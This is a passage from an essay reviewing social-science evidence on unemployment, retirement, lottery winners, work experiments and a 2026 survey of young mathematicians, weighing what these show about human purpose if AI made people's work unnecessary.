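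The drop in motivation came when people went back to working without AI, although the headlines were about AI making work boring. People may have found the work more tedious after having help, without feeling that AI had made them useless. The tasks were also short and had no lasting importance to them. The experiments therefore give a reason to worry about motivation in jobs where people use AI for only some tasks, but they hardly test what happens when AI can do everything.

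What people do while they work with AI seems to matter too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* suggests that people who are passive in the early creative stages of a task may be less satisfied and produce worse work. Better writers may suffer more from being left out. Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap would predict this, since better writers have more to contribute and so lose more of the credit.

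Being replaced by a machine may hurt less than being replaced by a person. In 2019 Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people tended to prefer that other workers be replaced by people rather than robots, but tended to prefer a robot when they imagined losing their own jobs. Being replaced by a robot threatened their economic future more but their self-worth less. Part of the pain of being replaced therefore seems to come from comparing oneself with the person who takes over. If machines surpassed everyone, that part might largely disappear. But the participants only imagined losing their jobs, and people are often poor at predicting how they will feel.

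### The village of Marienthal

The best-known study of people without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of almost 1,500 people. Its textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930, and in about three-quarters of the families nobody had a regular job. The researchers collected diaries, school essays and records of what families ate, and timed people walking down the main street. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933.

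The researchers had expected people to use their free time, but most did less than before. The number of books that villagers borrowed from the library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. The men walked slowly and often stopped in the street. When the researchers asked them to write down what they did each hour, many could remember hardly anything. One man wrote about his morning, "in the meantime, midday comes around."

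The women had also lost their jobs at the mill, but their days remained full because they still had to cook, mend clothes and look after children, now with far less money. The researchers wrote that the women were merely unpaid, not really unemployed. This supports the idea that being needed protects people, since the women's families needed them. But many of the women wanted to go back to the mill, both for the wages and because they missed having company.

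Marienthal was also desperately poor, and families with lower incomes tended to have lower morale. The researchers sorted 100 families by attitude. Families they called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult. The average was 30 for resigned families, 25 for despairing families and 19 for apathetic families. Because the study covered one village and had no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the apathy came from having nothing to do and how much from having too little to eat.

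Jahoda later developed a theory of what people get from a job besides pay. In a 1982 book she listed five things:

- a structure for the day
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a share in purposes larger than one's own
- status and identity
- regular activity

*Meaning making in retirement transition*, a study of retired people in Slovakia, has a similar list and adds a sense of accomplishment. Of the things listed, only a share in larger purposes is close to being needed. A choir or a football club can provide the rest, and on some accounts the larger purpose too. If Jahoda was right, people in a world that doesn't need their work could recover much of what they lose with their jobs. Most would first have to find or build the institutions, which few people in Marienthal managed to do.

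### Unemployment and mental health

Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people at one time and 87 that followed people over time. They published the analysis in 2009. To put different questionnaires on one scale, they calculated

d = (average distress of unemployed people − average distress of employed people) / standard deviation

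where the standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary. The result was 0.51, which means that the average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of employed people. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people.

Distressed people may also be more likely to lose their jobs or less likely to find new ones. Paul and Moser found some evidence of this, but the effect was weak. Studies of events such as factory closures, in which people lose their jobs whatever their state of mind, showed that unemployment causes distress.

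Unemployment did more psychological harm in countries where incomes were very unequal or where the state gave unemployed people little protection. This suggests that money explains part of the effect, although countries differ in many other ways. About two-thirds of unemployed people did not have psychological problems. The studies measured distress and self-esteem more often than meaning, and someone can be anxious about the rent and still find life meaningful.

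### Giving people something to do

In an experiment published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra separated the effects of work from those of pay. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to three groups. One group received weekly cash, another received the same amount for doing simple work, and a comparison group received neither the work nor the same payments. The jobs improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

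This is strong evidence that a job can give people more than money, because the jobs were assigned at random, but it doesn't show which part of the job helped. The refugees had very little else to do, so they may have valued the routine or the standing that came with a job more than being useful to anyone.

Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues analysed surveys of more than 71,000 people in Britain for a 2019 paper. When people without paid work took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30%. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit, though a full-time job should have helped more than one day a week if people felt better in proportion to how much they contributed. Having some place in the world of work may be enough, which would be reassuring if machines left people only a little to do. But people weren't assigned to these jobs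 at random, and someone who is already recovering may be more likely to take one.

In a Baltimore trial called Experience Corps, researchers randomly chose half of 702 people aged 60 and over to help children in primary schools for about 15 hours a week. Over two years, the volunteers reported a stronger wish to help the next generation than the comparison group did, and a stronger sense that they had done so. The second result is partly to be expected, because people who have spent two years helping children have good reason to say that they helped. Still, this is one of the few studies in which researchers gave people a role where others needed them.

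### Retirement and the sense of purpose

In a survey of 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60, fully retired people also reported a weaker sense of purpose than people who were still working (Best and Hill, 2020, *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*). Partly retired people did not differ from those still working, which is consistent with the British finding about short working hours.

Comparisons like this can mislead, because illness or the death of a spouse can weaken someone's sense of purpose and also lead them to retire. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans tried to avoid this problem in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2021. They used survey data from 8,113 Americans, who answered questions about their sense of purpose every four years.

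Americans can first claim a reduced state pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many retire at those ages, but nobody's sense of purpose has any influence on when they turn 62. The researchers could therefore compare how much retirement and purpose each changed at these ages, allowing for the gradual effects of getting older. In its simplest form, the calculation is

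effect of retiring = change in average purpose at the pension age / change in the share retired

Reaching 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points. If average purpose also rose by 0.05 standard deviations at 62, and only because of retirement, then retiring raised the sense of purpose of people who retired because of the pension by an average of 0.05 / 0.17, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

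In a simple comparison, retired people's sense of purpose was 0.21 standard deviations lower than working people's. Following the same people over time reduced the gap to 0.08. When the researchers used pension ages to estimate the effect, retiring instead raised people's sense of purpose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.07 to 0.57. The benefit was clearest in the first four years. After that the estimate was 0.20, but the true effect could have been zero, so some of the improvement may wear off as the novelty does.

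The result applies only to people who retired because they had reached a pension age. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a degree. A cleaner who has disliked her job for years may well find more purpose without it, but we can't infer from this result what would happen to a surgeon who loves operating and would have worked until 75. Yemiscigil and colleagues also left out people who had been unemployed, disabled or otherwise out of the labour force at any point in the survey, and these people may fare worst when they leave work.

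Other studies of retirement are less consistent. Settels and Bockerman (2025) list studies that found it improved people's quality of life, worsened it, or had no effect. In *Retirement and Loneliness*, Guthmuller, Heger and colleagues used differences in pension ages within and between European countries to study its effects. They found that retirement made people less lonely in the long run, apparently because they gradually became more active, but had no clear effect in the short run. It is fairly safe to conclude that retirement doesn't usually harm people the way unemployment does.

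### Why unemployment and retirement differ

Neither unemployed nor fully retired people do paid work. If people lost their sense of purpose simply because nobody needed their work, both groups should suffer in roughly the same way.

Most retired people also have a secure income, while many unemployed people are short of money and have to keep looking for work that they may not find. Many people choose when to retire, but few choose to lose a job. Retirement is respectable too, and people don't expect a 70-year-old to explain why she doesn't have a job.

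In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb showed how much respectability can matter. Long-term unemployed Germans became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no work before or after. People who retired from a job changed little on average. Being needed does not explain the improvement, because nobody needed the unemployed people's work any more than before. The more respectable label of "retired" might not explain all of it, since they may also have been relieved to stop applying for jobs.

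Unemployment also seems to hurt less when other people are out of work. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, were less unhappy when their partner was also unemployed or when regional unemployment was high, even though that made jobs harder to find. If nobody had a job, the comparison with working people that hurts unemployed people today would no longer exist.

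The effect of retiring also depends on the job. *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* includes interviews with retired people, some of whom felt guilty that they no longer did anything useful. A former nurse found it odd not to be a nurse, because she had been one even when she wasn't at work. Another person said, "I am JUST retired." But someone who had disliked their job for its last few years said they had lost only a part of their identity that they didn't like. These few accounts can't show how common each reaction is, but they fit the American finding about people who leave unsatisfying jobs.

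The comparison with retirement is limited in two ways. Many retired people are still very much needed, because they look after grandchildren or a sick partner. Retired people can also feel that they have already done their share. Someone who grew up in a post-instrumental world could not say that, and might have more in common with a young person who has never found a job.

### Lottery winners

Studies of lottery winners help separate the need for money from the need for work, because chance decides who gets the money. In a study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference lasted more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

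Most lottery winners didn't quit working. In 2017 Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and Matthew Notowidigdo reported that winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned about $1,000 a year less. Anna Hedenus and Bengt Furåker surveyed more than 400 Swedish winners and found that about six in ten kept working exactly as before.

These findings suggest that money without effort doesn't make people miserable, and that most people don't work only because they have to. But most of the prizes were too small to live on for life, so many winners still needed their wages. A nurse who wins the lottery also still has patients who need care. The studies therefore show what happens when people depend less on work, but they don't cover people whose work is no longer needed.

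### Young mathematicians in 2026

Early-career mathematicians are among the few groups who have faced the possibility that AI would make their training unnecessary. In October 2026 the MIT doctoral students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. It began as a questionnaire for their own department, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6.

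Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do mathematical research, while 10% felt more motivated. About 70% thought that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9% thought they had become more likely. When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said very unhappy and six said very happy. In total, 76.5% of those who answered would be unhappy to some degree, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

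Established mathematicians often suggest that people could explain the proofs that AI produces. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than only explain proofs. This seems surprising, because their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a subject deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third.

One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there. On this view, people understand less from explaining a finished proof than from finding one. Others doubted that anyone would pay many young people to explain proofs, and they expected AI to take over that job too.

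The answers combine worries about meaning with worries about money. About 76% of respondents expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and 7% expected it to make getting one easier. One respondent imagined a university choosing between paying a postdoc $40,000 a year and buying a professor $2,000 of computing. A postdoc at risk of being replaced this way could lose motivation even if they found mathematics as meaningful as ever.

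The researchers state that the sample is not representative, because people volunteered for it. This could have inflated the result considerably. If mathematicians who had become less likely to stay were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up 70% of respondents but only 54% of those who saw the survey. That is still a majority, but it would suggest a smaller crisis.

Events unrelated to AI can also change young researchers' plans quickly. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the US government began cutting research funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier. Similar cuts may also have made mathematicians less secure. But the mathematicians described a change during the summer and autumn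 of 2026, and most said they would be unhappy if AI solved their problem, which a lack of funding can't explain. AI was probably a major cause of the change, although the mathematicians' survey can't show how much of it came from fear of unemployment.

The respondents also answered the survey in the middle of a shock. DeepTech quotes one young mathematician as saying they felt completely useless. Respondents may eventually act differently from how they expected to at the time, and nobody can tell from the survey how they will feel in ten years.

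### What people say in polls

In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries to say in their own words what makes their life meaningful. In the typical country, 38% mentioned their family and 25% their job or career. Among Americans, 17% mentioned their job. People may leave out things they take for granted, so a job could matter more than these figures suggest. But the answers don't fit the idea that meaning comes only from useful work, unless looking after a family counts as work.

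Polls about AI cover jobs much more often than purpose, though some cover related subjects. In June 2025, Pew asked roughly 5,000 Americans how AI would affect certain human abilities. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. About 53% thought it would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% thought it would make them better. Elon University asked about purpose more directly in a survey of about 300 technology experts for a report that year. More of them expected AI to harm people's sense of identity and purpose by 2035 than expected it to help.

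These are forecasts by people who have never lived in the world they are predicting. The Elon experts were also volunteers. The polls are good evidence that many people are worried, but weak evidence that the worry is justified.

### Why none of these groups lives in a post-instrumental world

Unemployed people usually lose income, status and contact with others as well as their usefulness. In a post-instrumental world, people might be rich, and nobody would look down on them for not having a job. Studies of unemployment therefore probably overestimate the harm of not being needed.

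Studies of retired people and lottery winners may understate how hard life would be in a future where people are no longer needed. The people in these studies still have families who need them, and they live among others who do useful work. A retired teacher can take pride in her forty years of teaching because the people around her agree that it was important. If her grandchildren learn everything from machines, they might never understand why she was proud of it.

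To test the claim directly, researchers would need to follow a community where incomes were secure and nobody's effort was necessary, for long enough to include people who had grown up there. Averaging the two sets of results wouldn't correct the errors in them, because nobody knows how large either error is, and a better survey of the same people wouldn't remove the problem either.

The experiments are limited in a different way, because they take away only one way of being useful at a time. The students who watched their Lego figures being taken apart had a pointless task for an hour, but they could then go back to lives in which other people needed them. The refugees who got no job could still care for their children. Some ways of being useful may replace each other, so losing one might do little harm to a person who has several others, while losing the last one might do a great deal.
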